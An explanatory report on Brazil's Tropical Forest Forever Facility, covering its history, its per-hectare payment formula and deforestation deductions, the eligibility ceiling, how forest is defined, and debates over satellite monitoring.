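# The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and paying for each hectare of standing forest

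## What the facility is and where it came from

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) is a scheme led by Brazil that would pay tropical countries about $4 a year for every hectare of rainforest they keep standing. Brazil launched it in November 2025 in the Amazonian city of Belém, at the leaders' summit of COP30, that year's United Nations climate conference.

The facility is meant to address an old problem in the economics of land. A landholder who clears a hectare can sell the timber, plant crops and keep the income. A standing hectare stores carbon, shelters species and helps bring rain to distant farms, but most of the people who benefit live elsewhere and pay nothing, so the owner usually earns little or nothing from these services. In the Government of Brazil's *Tropical Forest Finance Facility (TFFF)* (2024), the finance and environment ministries estimated the annual net profit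 on a hectare of Brazilian soy at about $400, though they noted in a footnote that nobody had double-checked the figure. According to the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, the world's humid tropical primary forest shrank by 8% between 2002 and 2022, a loss nearly the size of Pakistan.

Brazil proposes that the rest of the world pay for standing tropical forest out of investment profits instead of aid budgets. A fund would raise $125 billion at low interest, buy bonds that yield more, and pass the surplus to tropical countries at a flat rate per hectare. Satellites would measure the forest every year. For each hectare cleared or burned, a country would lose the payment on many other hectares (the deduction), and a country that cleared more than 0.5% of its forest in a year would get nothing (the eligibility ceiling). Up to 74 countries, with more than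 a billion hectares between them, could take part, according to the scheme's own overview (TFFF, 2025). The scheme would cover only moist broadleaf forest, so dry woodland and savannah would earn no payment. Governments would choose how to spend the money within their forest policies, except that at least 20% must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The facility sets the rules, checks each country's forest data and pays out, while a second body, the Tropical Forest Investment Fund (TFIF), earns the money. The facility would have its own board but no legal personality, and would operate under the World Bank's. The fund would be a separate legal entity, with its assets kept separate from the facility's. Governments and foundations would put in $25 billion of sponsor capital, which is long-term money that takes the first losses. Private investors would lend up to $100 billion of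 senior debt, which the fund must service before anything else.

Payments to forest countries come from the spread, the gap between what the investment fund earns and what its capital costs. In *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2025), the Government of Brazil gives an example in which the bonds yield 7.6% and the capital costs 4.9%, leaving a spread of 2.7%, or about $3.4 billion a year on $125 billion. The fund pays interest to private lenders first, then to sponsors, and forest countries receive what remains, up to the promised rate. In a bad year the rate per hectare would fall, possibly with catch-up payments later, but forest countries would never owe the fund money.

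### Forest loss, baselines and two ways to pay

Deforestation is the removal of forest, as when a rancher clears fifty hectares to plant grass. Degradation is damage that thins a forest without removing it. For example, a fire may burn through the undergrowth and kill the young trees but leave the tallest alive, and the land still counts as forest.

The UN already has a framework, REDD+ ("reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation"), for rewarding countries that lose less forest than a baseline. For example, a country with 40 million hectares of forest might tighten enforcement and cut its annual clearing from 100,000 hectares to 70,000. A donor or a buyer of carbon credits could then pay it for the emissions avoided by sparing the other 30,000 hectares, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

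The 100,000 hectares in this example are the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the payment. Nobody can observe a baseline, because the country did receive the payment. If soy prices fell that year and farmers would have cleared only 70,000 hectares even without the payment, then the payment prevented no clearing. It lacked additionality, the extent to which a payment changes what the recipient does.

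A reduction payment is money for doing less damage than a baseline predicts. A stock payment is a recurring sum for the amount of something that still exists. At $4 a hectare, a hypothetical country with 40 million hectares of forest would earn up to $160 million a year before deductions, and nobody would have to estimate how much it would otherwise have cleared. The facility compares this year's forest with last year's, both of which can be observed by satellite.

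Additionality still matters even though nobody has to calculate it. In the forests the scheme covers, the two satellite datasets that Brazil's planners used show average yearly losses of 0.31% and about 0.63% in recent years, so more than 99 hectares in every 100 survive from one year to the next without the facility. Most of the $4 payments would therefore go to hectares in no immediate danger. If the scheme changes what governments do, it will be because of the money they forfeit for each hectare lost or what they do with the income.

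### Why Brazil wanted something besides REDD+

Suppose the invented country keeps improving until clearing stops altogether. Its payments for reducing clearing eventually end, though the pressure to clear may be as strong as ever. ART-TREES, the main independent standard for countries that want to sell REDD+ credits, requires a new baseline every five years, drawn from the country's emissions over the previous five, and the baseline can never rise. If the country clears 100,000 hectares a year in one five-year period, 50,000 in the next and none after that, it can sell credits for avoided clearing only in the second and third periods. After that it can earn credits only for regrowth, which also runs out because a country cannot expand its forest forever.

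The Government of Brazil's case for the facility centred on a gap in REDD+. Payments under REDD+ decline as efforts against deforestation succeed, and a country with stable forest receives none for keeping it. Countries that have a great deal of forest and have never cleared much of it also struggle to earn reduction payments, because they would have to show that clearing was about to rise, and there is no widely accepted method for forecasting that. Brazil named Gabon and Costa Rica as places where the new money could fill the gap. It had already argued in 2024 that existing programmes reward flows, meaning changes in forest and carbon, and that none simply pays a country for its stock, the forest it has kept.

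Earlier ways of paying for forests also drew practical complaints. To collect on results under REDD+, a country typically needs a national strategy, an agreed baseline, reports on social and environmental safeguards and an outside assessment of the results, and often has to settle who owns the carbon. The facility would require none of these, but a country would need an approved satellite monitoring system, a way to receive and share out the money, and a public list of the policies the money pays for. Garo Batmanian, who heads Brazil's forest service and coordinates the TFFF, told Semafor in *Brazil launches forest conservation fund at COP30* (2025) that tying payouts to carbon emissions had held back earlier attempts to raise money for forests. Carbon markets had also proved unpredictable, and grants depended on the budgets of whichever government was in office.

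The argument is strongest for a country whose clearing is already close to zero. Where clearing is still fast, a payment for reducing it rewards the change that matters most, and the eligibility ceiling would exclude such a country from the facility anyway. Brazil accepts this and presents the two as stages, with REDD+ paying a country while it brings clearing down and the facility paying it afterwards. Countries in between could draw on both for a time, which Brazil does not consider a major problem because there is so little money. Brazil also has its own interest in the facility, since it holds more tropical forest than any other country and is one of the few that have recently slowed forest loss.

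### From a treasurer's idea to the launch in Belém

The financial idea is older than Brazil's involvement. *How the multibillion-dollar COP30 forest facility came to be* (Saldinger and Chase-Lubitz, 2025) reports that Kenneth Lay came up with it in 2009, when he was treasurer of the World Bank. Lay said that the large economies would never simply hand over cash and that the scheme must not compete with other aid, "so we made it an investment rather than a grant." A loan is easier for a government to defend at home than a gift because it expects the money back with interest. Lay had informal help from Christopher Egerton-Warburton, founder of the London finance firm Lion's Head Global Partners. Egerton-Warburton had worked on forest finance around the Copenhagen climate talks, as allAfrica's *Banking On Forests* recounts, and he later designed the financial structure of Brazil's version.

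Lay set out the plan in a 2018 paper with Michele de Nevers, Patricia Bliss-Guest and Michael Wolosin at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that dates the idea to that paper. The facility was then called the Tropical Forest Finance Facility. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes the design as a kind of sovereign wealth fund for forests, in which rich countries and private investors would lend money to the fund, and the fund would invest it in the debt markets of tropical forest countries and pay out the excess returns each year as "rainforest rewards".

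Brazil also drew on another of the same think tank's ideas, "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor pays for a result and lets the recipient decide how to achieve it and how to spend the reward. The donor needs only a good measure of progress and a credible way to verify it. Brazil's planners thought satellite images of forest cover supplied both, which largely explains why the scheme is so hands-off.

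Brazil took up the plan in late 2023, when its environment minister, Marina Silva, and its finance minister, Fernando Haddad, announced it at COP28, the climate conference in Dubai. In September 2024 twelve governments came together in an informal steering committee. Six of them had forest to protect: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Colombia, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The other six were possible sponsors: Norway, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The United States left the talks after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

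Brazil developed the design publicly through a series of concept notes. The first, from July 2024, already had the $125 billion target, the $4 rate, the 0.5% ceiling and the heavy deduction for clearing. Those features remain, but much else has changed.

| | July 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree cover needed to count as forest | 10% | 20% | 20–30% |
| Hectares deducted per hectare burned | 100 | 25 | 35 |
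| Share for Indigenous peoples and local communities | A share for those who conserve forests, size to be agreed | At least 20% | At least 20%, with suspension of payments for breaches |
| After the sponsors have their capital back | Forest countries continue the fund or wind it up | Forest countries continue the fund or wind it up | The fund continues on retained profits |

By February 2025 the scheme had its two arms and its present name, with "Forever" in place of "Finance". Brazil had also added a steeper deduction for countries that clear forest faster, and had begun to average forest loss over three years so that one bad season would count for less. The assumed spread fell from 3.1% in the first note to 2.7% in the second, and the forecast annual sum for forest countries fell from $3.9 billion to $3.4 billion, but the rate stayed at $4 a hectare. Paying that rate for a billion hectares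 would cost $4 billion a year, so the forecast sum would be enough only if deductions reduced the payments.

The third concept note came out on 21 August 2025 (Das, 2025, *Plant-for-the-Planet welcomes TFFF Concept Note 3*). Most of its changes answered complaints from civil society and Indigenous groups. Chase-Lubitz (2025) reported in *Brazil's forest finance plan takes shape ahead of COP30* that Brazil had opened a second channel for the money, through an international agency such as the UN Development Programme, for when it would not go through a national government. The investment fund could no longer buy assets tied to coal, peat, oil or gas. Brazil also added a rule against leakage, which happens when clearing moves from places that are counted to places that are not. If a country's savannahs began turning into farmland much faster, it would have to report this and could lose its benefits.

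Fire remained the only kind of degradation that would cost a country money. Andrew Deutz of the World Wildlife Fund, who had followed the design from the start, told Chase-Lubitz that everyone involved thought this was inadequate but could not agree on anything better. A technical committee would continue to review the question.

Deutz estimated that the August text was about 90% final. The main unfinished part was the financial model, including what the fund would invest in and what credit rating it could expect. Brazil planned to settle the model in October. Brazil published another version of the concept note that month, and the World Bank's board agreed that the bank would act as trustee and interim host.

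By then the scheme also had critics. It supports the aims of the UN conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification but belongs to none of them. Liane Schalatek of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German policy institute, told Carbon Brief that this gave rich countries an excuse to neglect the funds they are legally bound to support. Sarah Colenbrander of the British think tank ODI feared that the scheme would split up the available money without adding to it. Lay had always answered that worry by saying that sponsors would lend the money, not give it away, but this holds only as long as governments draw forty-year loans and grants from separate budgets.

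Brazil launched the facility on 6 November 2025, a few days before the main conference opened. Fern's *What is the Tropical Forests Forever Facility (TFFF)?* (2025) reports that 53 countries endorsed it. Endorsing the facility did not commit a country to pay for it, and sponsors pledged $6.7 billion that month of the $25 billion Brazil had asked for.

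## How a country's annual payment is calculated

A country's annual payment depends on how much eligible forest it has, how much it cleared or burned that year, and what rate per hectare the investment fund can afford. The main rules appear in TFFF's *Note conceptuelle 3.0* (2025), the official French overview of the August 2025 concept note. Brazil has since updated the note, and *Forest Monitoring*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes an FAO eligibility guide that relies on version 3.1. The deductions for cleared or burned forest seem unchanged, since Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) gave the same figures that November.

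The rules could still change. The facility's interim board adopted a charter in July 2026, but the detailed rules will go into an operations manual. As of September, work on that manual had not formally started (TFFF, 2026).

### From hectares to dollars

The calculation begins with a country's eligible forest, meaning moist broadleaf forest that satellite images show is dense enough to qualify. According to WWF's guide to the scheme, restored forest also counts, so a country can raise its payment by letting forest grow back.

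Each eligible hectare would earn about $4 a year. The rate would rise with inflation, but by no more than 2% a year. At 2%, it would reach about $4.88 after ten years, but if prices rose by 3% a year, that would be worth about $3.63 in today's money. The $4 rate is only a target. It was still "indicative" when the Dutch government pledged up to $500 million in October 2026, according to Report's *Netherlands pledges $500M to protect tropical forests* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story.

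The facility then subtracts hectares for damage. For each hectare cleared, a country loses the payment on 100 hectares if it clears less than 0.3% of its forest a year, and on 200 hectares if it clears between 0.3% and 0.5%. A country that clears more than 0.5% receives nothing. For each hectare degraded by fire, a country loses the payment on 35 hectares.

For a country at or below the ceiling, these rules amount to the following formula:

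*P* = *p* × (*E* − *d* × *L* − 35 × *F*)

*P* is the year's payment, *p* is the rate per hectare, *E* is the number of eligible hectares, *L* is the number of hectares cleared that year and *F* is the number degraded by fire. The multiplier *d* is 100 or 200, depending on the clearing rate. If the deductions exceed *E*, the payment is zero, because forest countries never owe the fund money.

Suppose a country has 50 million hectares of eligible forest and no fires. If it cleared nothing, it would receive $200 million. If it cleared 0.1% of its forest, or 50,000 hectares, it would lose the payment on 5 million hectares, worth $20 million, and receive $180 million. If it cleared 0.29%, or 145,000 hectares, it would lose $58 million and receive $142 million. If it cleared 0.1% and fire degraded another 100,000 hectares, it would lose an extra $14 million and receive $166 million.

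At the full $4 rate, each cleared hectare reduces the country's payment by $400 or $800, and each burned hectare reduces it by $140. Some older descriptions give $100 for a burned hectare because the deduction was then 25 hectares. According to Plant-for-the-Planet, a reforestation charity that supports the scheme, after the first three years the facility would review the rule that only fire counts as degradation.

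The multipliers let a small payment create a much larger incentive, because the facility deducts 100 times the payment on a standing hectare for each hectare lost. With a flat $4 and no deductions, a government that allowed a hectare to be cleared would lose only $4 a year. A flat rate of $400 would be a stronger incentive, but it would cost $400 billion a year for a billion hectares. Fern describes the purpose of the multipliers as keeping countries with low deforestation moving towards zero.

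Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 1.3 million hectares in 2021 to 671,200 in 2024. Mongabay estimated that this reduction could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars under these rules. It comes to about $250 million at $400 a hectare and about $500 million at $800.

It is less clear that a $400 deduction is enough to save a particular hectare. Brazil's ministries thought a hectare of soy earned about that much in a year, but the farmer earns the profit every year, while the country loses $400 in the year of the clearing and $4 a year afterwards. The treasury bears the loss and the farmer keeps the profit, so the deduction affects the farmer only if the government responds with enforcement, taxes or payments of its own. It may still have good reason to do so, since it collects only part of the farmer's profit in tax.

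A country would need to restore 100 hectares of forest to cancel the deduction for clearing one hectare in the same year, though the restored hectares would keep earning $4 each in later years.

### What happens at 0.3%

The rule for countries that clear between 0.3% and 0.5% of their forest could work in two ways. The facility could deduct 200 hectares for every hectare cleared that year. Or it could deduct 100 for each hectare up to 0.3% and 200 for each hectare beyond that, just as a higher income tax rate usually applies only to income above a threshold. For the country with 50 million hectares and no fires, the first method would deduct 15 million hectares more than the second.

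| Clearing rate | Hectares cleared | Payment if the doubled deduction applies to all clearing | Payment if it applies only to clearing above 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | $180 million | $180 million |
| 0.29% | 145,000 | $142 million | $142 million |
| 0.31% | 155,000 | $76 million | $136 million |
| 0.4% | 200,000 | $40 million | $100 million |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | $0 | $60 million |
| 0.51% | 255,000 | $0 | $0 |

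The official wording suggests that the doubled deduction applies to all of a country's clearing. In TFFF's French overview, each cleared hectare cancels payment for 100 hectares when the national deforestation rate is below 0.3%, and for 200 when it is between 0.3% and 0.5%. The rule does not split a year's clearing into two portions. TFFF's *Nota conceptual 3.0* (2025), the Spanish version, has the same wording. The arithmetic also fits, because deducting 200 hectares for each hectare cleared would reduce the payment to zero exactly at the 0.5% ceiling. However, neither overview contains a formula or a worked example, and the operations manual could still limit the doubling to clearing above 0.3%.

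If the doubled deduction does apply to all clearing, the payment drops suddenly at 0.3%. The country in the example would receive almost $140 million just below that rate and $80 million at it, so clearing a single extra hectare could cost it about $60 million. Sparing 10,000 hectares would lower its rate from 0.31% to 0.29% and raise its payment by $66 million, or $6,600 per hectare. If the rate doesn't cross 0.3%, sparing a hectare adds only $400 below that rate or $800 above it.

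A government close to the line would therefore have a very strong reason to prevent a little more clearing. It would have an equally strong reason to dispute the data, because a change of mapping method could bring in as much money as a year of enforcement. The two satellite datasets that Brazil's planners used differed by about 0.3 percentage points in average yearly forest loss, more than the gap between the 0.3% line and the ceiling.

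The drop matters less to a country further from the threshold. At 0.4%, the country in the example would have to spare more than 50,000 hectares in a year before it gained the extra $60 million. If the government thought that impossible, its only incentive would be the ordinary $800 for each hectare spared.

If the doubled deduction applied only to clearing above 0.3%, the sudden drop in payment would move from 0.3% to the 0.5% ceiling. The country would receive $60 million at 0.5% and nothing just above it. The drop would still be 30% of the full payment, but it would affect countries about to leave the scheme instead of those doing moderately well within it.

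### The ceiling and the countries above it

To join, a country would need a clearing rate of no more than 0.5%, averaged over the previous three years, Carbon Brief reports. Inesc (2025), a Brazilian policy institute, adds that the rate must be falling in the year the country joins. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) Solutions Dialogue*, a member must then keep its rate steady or reduce it further. Taken literally, that requirement would be hard for a country with almost no clearing to meet, because a few new farms could raise its rate.

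Averaging protects a country's eligibility from one bad year. If a country cleared 0.3% of its forest in one year, 0.4% in the next and 0.7% in the third, its average would be about 0.47%, below the ceiling. It would probably still receive nothing for the third year, because the deduction of 200 hectares for each hectare cleared would equal 140% of its forest. If the facility also used the average to calculate the deduction, a country with 50 million hectares of forest would receive about $13 million. The official overviews require the three-year average at entry but do not specify whether it also applies to deductions.

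Averaging also delays the reward for improvement. A country that cleared 0.9% of its forest in one year, then 0.4%, then 0.3% would have an average of about 0.53%, so it could not join even though its latest rate was well below the ceiling.

Only developing countries can take part. The first concept note (TFFF, 2024) excluded high-income countries, using a threshold from the World Bank's lending arm. The August 2025 version instead uses the list of developing countries kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, according to Inesc. Under this rule, 74 countries could take part. A country on the list would not become ineligible just because its income rose above a fixed threshold.

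Plant-for-the-Planet's *Mapping the TFFF* estimates that 20 of the 74 countries would qualify today and another 20 are close. It puts Brazil's first payment at about $568 million, a little over a third of what Brazil could earn with no clearing or fire. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which helped design the scheme, has 99.7 million eligible hectares and could earn up to $399 million a year. It would currently receive nothing because its three-year average deforestation rate is above 0.5%.

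In *Three days to TFFF launch*, the charity Plant-for-the-Planet also counted China as ineligible and put its lost payments at up to $296 million a year. It estimated that Indonesia could earn up to $447 million, but only if its clearing rate was falling. These figures come from a supporter of the fund, not from official forecasts, and assume the fund meets its full fundraising target.

A country above the deforestation ceiling earns nothing for reducing its clearing if it remains above the ceiling. If a country with 50 million hectares of forest cut its annual clearing from 1% to 0.8%, it would spare 100,000 hectares and receive nothing. A country with the same forest area that cut its clearing from 0.2% to zero would also spare 100,000 hectares, but would receive an extra $40 million.

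Members of the scheme can also end up with no payment. At 0.4% clearing, with the doubled deduction on all of it, the country in the example would be paid for only 10 million hectares. Fire on about 286,000 hectares would reduce the payment to zero. Further burning that year would not change the payment, although the government might still worry about exceeding the ceiling or failing to keep its rate steady. The incentive to send out more firefighters would therefore weaken in bad fire years, when it is most needed.

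In response to complaints about the deforestation ceiling, WRI says the facility is meant to reward countries that already clear fairly little forest, and that the prospect of joining would encourage others to clear less. WRI would consider it a success if Bolivia, which has one of the world's highest deforestation rates, eventually qualified.

This reply is plausible for countries just above the ceiling, but the size of the incentive depends on the deduction rule. If the doubled deduction applied to all clearing, a country with 50 million hectares that cut its clearing rate to 0.49% would earn only $4 million. Under the same rule, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would receive about $40 million at a rate of 0.45% and without fires, compared with about $160 million if the doubled deduction applied only to clearing above 0.3%. The harsher rule gives a country little reason to cut clearing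 to just under the ceiling, though it rewards one that gets below 0.3%.

The government of a country like Bolivia would also have to pay for enforcement and accept lost farm income for several years before the country could join under the three-year average. The Korea Times' *How to conserve tropical forests* (2026) argues that governments may not be swayed by money that is uncertain and may not arrive while they are in office. The Jakarta Post's *Who will pay to preserve tropical forests?* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that payments for standing forest could make governments more willing to adopt REDD+ strategies. REDD+ could then reward a country in the years when the facility pays it nothing, if a donor or a buyer of carbon credits came forward.

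### When the fund earns too little for $4

Forest countries receive only what is left after lenders and sponsors are paid, so their payments would shrink first if returns fell, as the consultancy Vista Analyse noted in a 2025 report for Regnskogfondet, Norway's rainforest foundation. Sponsors would lose money next, and market investors last.

A lower rate would also weaken the deductions, because the facility takes them in hectares rather than dollars. Suppose the rate fell to $2 a hectare in a year when the country in the example cleared 0.1% of its forest. The facility would still deduct 5 million of the country's 50 million hectares, but it would pay $90 million instead of $180 million. Each cleared hectare would cost the country $200 instead of $400.

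Clearing would still cost the country 10% of its payment, but the penalty in dollars would be half as large. The profit from soy or cattle on a cleared hectare would not fall with the fund's returns, so a government comparing the two would have less reason to protect its forest in the fund's worst years. Later catch-up payments could restore some of the incentive, but the facility does not guarantee them, and a finance minister facing an election might not count on them.

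A smaller fund would also reduce payments. Plant-for-the-Planet estimates that halving the planned sponsor capital could halve payments, because the fund could borrow and invest only half as much. By November 2026, sponsors had pledged $7.8 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World’s Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026). That is 31% of the $25 billion target. If private lending and profits shrank in the same proportion, and countries shared the money across the same billion hectares, the rate would be about $1.25 per hectare. A country would then lose $125 or $250 for each cleared hectare (100 or 200 times that rate), less than the $400 that The Jakarta Post gives for the current model.

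The rate might not fall that far at first. The fund plans to make its first payments in 2027, and if only about 20 countries had qualified by then, the money would be divided among fewer hectares. Deductions would also raise the rate, since each hectare deducted from one country's total should leave more money for the others, until the rate reaches $4.

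## What counts as standing forest, and what counts as loss

The payment formula requires measuring how much forest a country has and how much it cleared or burned. Both measurements depend on how the facility defines forest, and a forest can suffer serious damage without changing either one.

Land qualifies only inside the moist broadleaf forest zone, and each country must map where that zone ends, according to the UN's *Accessing the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2025). According to WRI, tree crowns within the zone must cover at least 20% to 30% of the ground, the trees must be at least 5 metres tall, and plantations do not count. The smallest patch the maps must show (the minimum mapping unit) would be one hectare. The same definition would apply in every country.

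### How much damage a hectare can take

Suppose a logging company removes the big trees from a hectare of old forest and cuts tracks to reach them, reducing canopy cover from 90% to 35%. The hectare still counts as forest, so the country still earns the full $4. If the loggers return and reduce the cover to 15%, the facility would treat the hectare as deforested because, according to Carbon Brief, the third concept note applies that label to any land that drops below the threshold. The country would lose at least $400 for the second round of logging, which removed 20 percentage points of canopy, but nothing for the first, which removed 55.

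Fern's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Briefing Note*, written with other environmental and Indigenous groups, objects to using one threshold everywhere, because primary forest canopy covers more than 80% of the ground in some regions. Forest ecologists quoted by Carbon Brief called the low threshold "not scientifically credible" and warned that it would allow payments for primary forest while it is being industrially logged. The facility responds that including thinner forest gives countries a reason to keep it.

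That answer is somewhat persuasive. A 60% threshold would count heavy logging in dense forest as loss, but naturally open forest and forest recovering from past damage would earn nothing, and a government could let farmers clear them without any deduction. A threshold that varied with each forest's natural density would solve both problems, but it would require estimates of how dense each forest should be, which the facility's planners wanted to avoid.

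A hectare with 25% cover counts as forest under a 20% threshold but not under a 30% one. If a country could choose its own threshold within that range, it would usually earn more by choosing 20%, because more land would qualify and loggers could thin the forest further before it counted as cleared.

The height rule mainly excludes shrubs and very young regrowth. *Human degradation of tropical moist forests is greater than previously estimated* combines satellite maps of forest change with laser measurements of canopy height from space, and estimates that selective logging lowers a forest's height by 15% and fire by 50%. A forest 30 metres tall would shrink to about 25 metres after logging or 15 metres after a fire, still far above the 5-metre minimum.

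The facility excludes plantations. Otherwise, a country could clear natural forest, plant eucalyptus and be paid again once the trees had grown. But whoever draws the maps has to tell planted trees from natural ones, and the two can look alike from above.

Small clearings are a different problem because a half-hectare patch is smaller than the mapping unit and may not register. If the facility averages canopy cover across each hectare, a farmer could clear two-thirds of a hectare with 90% cover and still leave an average of 30%. In a country with 50 million hectares of forest, 100,000 farmers who each cleared half a hectare would remove 50,000 hectares. At the lower deduction rate, that should cost the country $20 million, but the facility might deduct nothing.

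WRI wants the facility to match the mapping unit to the pixels of free satellite images, which are 30 or 10 metres across. A hectare contains about 11 of the larger pixels or 100 of the smaller ones, so a finer map would pick up many small clearings and logging roads. It would also produce more false alarms, since a cloud shadow or a single fallen tree can change one small pixel. It would therefore need more checking, because each hectare of false clearing would cost a country as much as a real one.

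### Why only fire counts as degradation

Fire is the only form of degradation, or damage short of clearing, that would reduce a country's payment. The facility would identify it from burn scars visible in satellite images. Das points out that fire directly causes only about a third of degradation. Most of the rest, including selective logging, would not reduce a country's payment during the scheme's first three years. The facility would review the rule after those three years and every five years thereafter.

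One reason for starting with fire is that degradation has no agreed definition. According to FAO's *Global Forest Resources Assessments*, interpretations are so inconsistent that it is hard to tell how much degradation there is, and FAO has set up a taskforce to write a standard definition. CIFOR-ICRAF, an international forestry research organisation, says the meaning varies between countries, monitoring systems and scientific disciplines. WRI's *Indicators of Forest Condition* lists human causes including destructive logging, firewood collection, pollution and overhunting. Hunters can kill all of a forest's large animals without damaging the canopy, so satellite images of tree cover would show no change.

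If the facility can count only one kind of damage at first, fire seems a sensible choice, because the height estimates suggest that it harms each hectare more than logging does. But the same study puts the yearly rate of degradation close to that of deforestation and finds little recovery even after 20 years, so counting only fire would leave out a large share of the damage.

The omission would also let a government sell logging rights, collect the fees and still receive the full rate on the logged forest. The government might face deductions for clearing later, because degraded forest often becomes farmland, but that could take many years. Until then, the deductions probably wouldn't protect the forest from logging. Federico Cammelli and colleagues found that policies focused on deforestation do not reduce degradation in the Brazilian Amazon (reported in the University of Cambridge's *Fire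 in the Brazilian Amazon*, 2026).

Critics have proposed several remedies. WRI would add damage from selective logging, roadbuilding, mining and some of the harm along forest edges, all of which it thinks can be detected in existing 30-metre or 10-metre images. Greenpeace (2025) wanted the facility to measure the yearly change in canopy cover and, where the data exist, check it against canopy height, biomass (the total mass of the vegetation) and signs of logging. This would record the fall from 90% to 35% even though the hectare never crossed the threshold.

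Mendham, Langston and colleagues (2026) also proposed changes in *Strengthen the Tropical Forests Forever Facility to safeguard forests and people*, a commentary in *Nature Ecology and Evolution*. According to a summary in Plans-for-the-Planet's newsletter issue *The TFFF at six months*, they recommend extending the fire deduction to other kinds of degradation, creating a formal process for revising the rules, and working with Indigenous peoples and local communities to develop indices of forest condition. These indices would record a forest's quality as well as its area. Local people could report the loss of animals or useful plants that satellites miss, though such reports would be harder to compare between countries.

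Mendham and colleagues want to make these improvements while keeping the facility simple, which may be difficult. Suppose the facility measured canopy change, counted 100 hectares that each lost one percentage point of cover as one degraded hectare, and applied the deduction for fire. An error of one point across 50 million hectares would then cost a country $70 million, more than a third of its maximum payment. Satellite estimates of canopy cover can easily be wrong by more than one point. A smaller deduction would limit the cost of such errors but also weaken the incentive to prevent logging.

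The best argument for a simple first version is that countries can join it and outsiders can check it. The third concept note also allows the facility to strengthen its criteria but not to weaken them, according to Das. The facility could therefore tighten a simple rule later, but it might struggle to drop an unreliable measure of logging. If it waits to add such a measure, though, governments may come to depend on income from logged forest and oppose the change when the review comes. Signs of logging that can already be detected, such as new roads through primary forest, seem a reasonable first addition.

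### Who measures the forest

The facility expects countries to use their own monitoring systems if these are good and transparent enough. A country without such a system could use an approved outside one, such as the European Union's tropical forest platform or Global Forest Watch. WRI, which describes these options, runs Global Forest Watch and so has a stake in how the facility uses outside data.

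National data has practical advantages. E-mc2.gr's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained* notes that Global Forest Watch records the loss of any tree cover from any cause, so a company harvesting its own plantation can appear as forest loss. A national agency may know where the plantations are. Governments are also more likely to accept a deduction based on their own figures, and they can use the same maps to send inspectors to new clearings.

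National monitoring systems also have gaps. Brazil's PRODES, run by its space research institute, INPE, records the complete clearing of natural forest for farming and mining but not selective logging or fire. Brazil would therefore need to combine PRODES with a separate record of burned land.

The government that supplies the data also receives the money, so it earns more if it reports less clearing, especially when clearing is close to the 0.3% limit. Without inventing figures, officials could choose whichever approved dataset showed less loss, classify doubtful patches as natural gaps, or change the method in a year when the old one gave an unfavorable result.

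The first safeguard is a check on the monitoring system. According to Inesc, a country sends details of its system to the facility's secretariat, which passes them to a third party to verify that the country meets the criteria. The country must also assess the system's technical compliance, transparency and autonomy, according to the UN document. Autonomy matters because an agency under a minister's control could be pressured to understate forest loss.

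An approved system can still produce wrong figures in a given year, so somebody also has to test the results. WRI recommends that countries publish data that outsiders can verify, use reproducible methods and validate their maps regularly. To validate a map, reviewers usually pick a sample of points, inspect detailed images of each and compare what they find with the map. This makes large-scale cheating risky, because anyone can get the underlying satellite images.

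Small errors are harder to catch. Suppose reviewers inspect 10,000 random points in a country that cleared exactly 0.3% of its forest. They would expect about 30 points to fall on newly cleared land, but could easily find anywhere from 19 to 41 by chance. Their estimate would then be between roughly 0.19% and 0.41%, which is too wide a range to show which side of the 0.3% threshold the country was on. They could narrow the range by placing more points where clearing is likely. Even then, it might be impossible to settle a disagreement of a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the facility would need a rule for whose figure to use.

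FAO says it is leading work on the monitoring sections of the operations manual with the World Bank and INPE, Brazil's space research institute. INPE has a great deal of experience in tracking tropical forests, but it is part of the Brazilian government, and Brazil expects to receive hundreds of millions of dollars under the rules INPE is helping to write. FAO has a milder conflict of interest because it helps set the standard and also helps countries produce the data.

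### When clearing moves elsewhere

A soy company that can no longer clear land in the Amazon might buy land in the Cerrado, Brazil's savannah, where clearing brings no deduction from Brazil's payments. The miombo woodlands of southern Africa face a similar risk. To discourage this, the facility would require countries to monitor and report changes in forests outside the scheme. According to WRI, a significant rise in clearing there could lead to closer scrutiny and a hold on payments.

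According to the UN document, countries would have to map their other forests only if these covered more than 10% of national territory. A country of 100 million hectares could therefore leave 9 million hectares of dry forest unmapped. Dry or sparse woodland is also harder to monitor, since trees are scattered and many lose their leaves for part of the year.

When Das reviewed the third concept note, the facility had not yet worked out the details of the suspension, including how large a rise in clearing is significant and which years to compare. Clearing in the Cerrado might rise because soy prices rose, even if no farmer had moved there from the Amazon. If the facility suspended payments after any large rise, it could punish a country for something the scheme did not cause. If it first required proof that the clearing had moved, it would have to estimate what would have happened without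 the payments, which is the same difficulty that baselines create under REDD+. A simple trigger seems more workable, but losing a whole year's payment is such a heavy penalty that the facility's board might hesitate to impose it.

The rule does not cover clearing that shifts from one country to another. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, warns that successful conservation in a country such as Brazil may push clearing into other countries. A country that received this extra clearing would lose money for it only if it belonged to the facility and was not already above the eligibility ceiling. Otherwise, no country would lose money for it.

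### Decisions on monitoring in 2026

Plans-for-the-Planet reported that Andrew Deutz of WWF called in April 2026 for an expert panel to spend six to eight months working out how to improve the monitoring. According to TFFF, the charter that the interim board adopted in July provides for a permanent technical and scientific advisory panel. FAO also leads work on better ways to monitor degraded forest, through a separate ad hoc expert group under an international partnership on forest observation.

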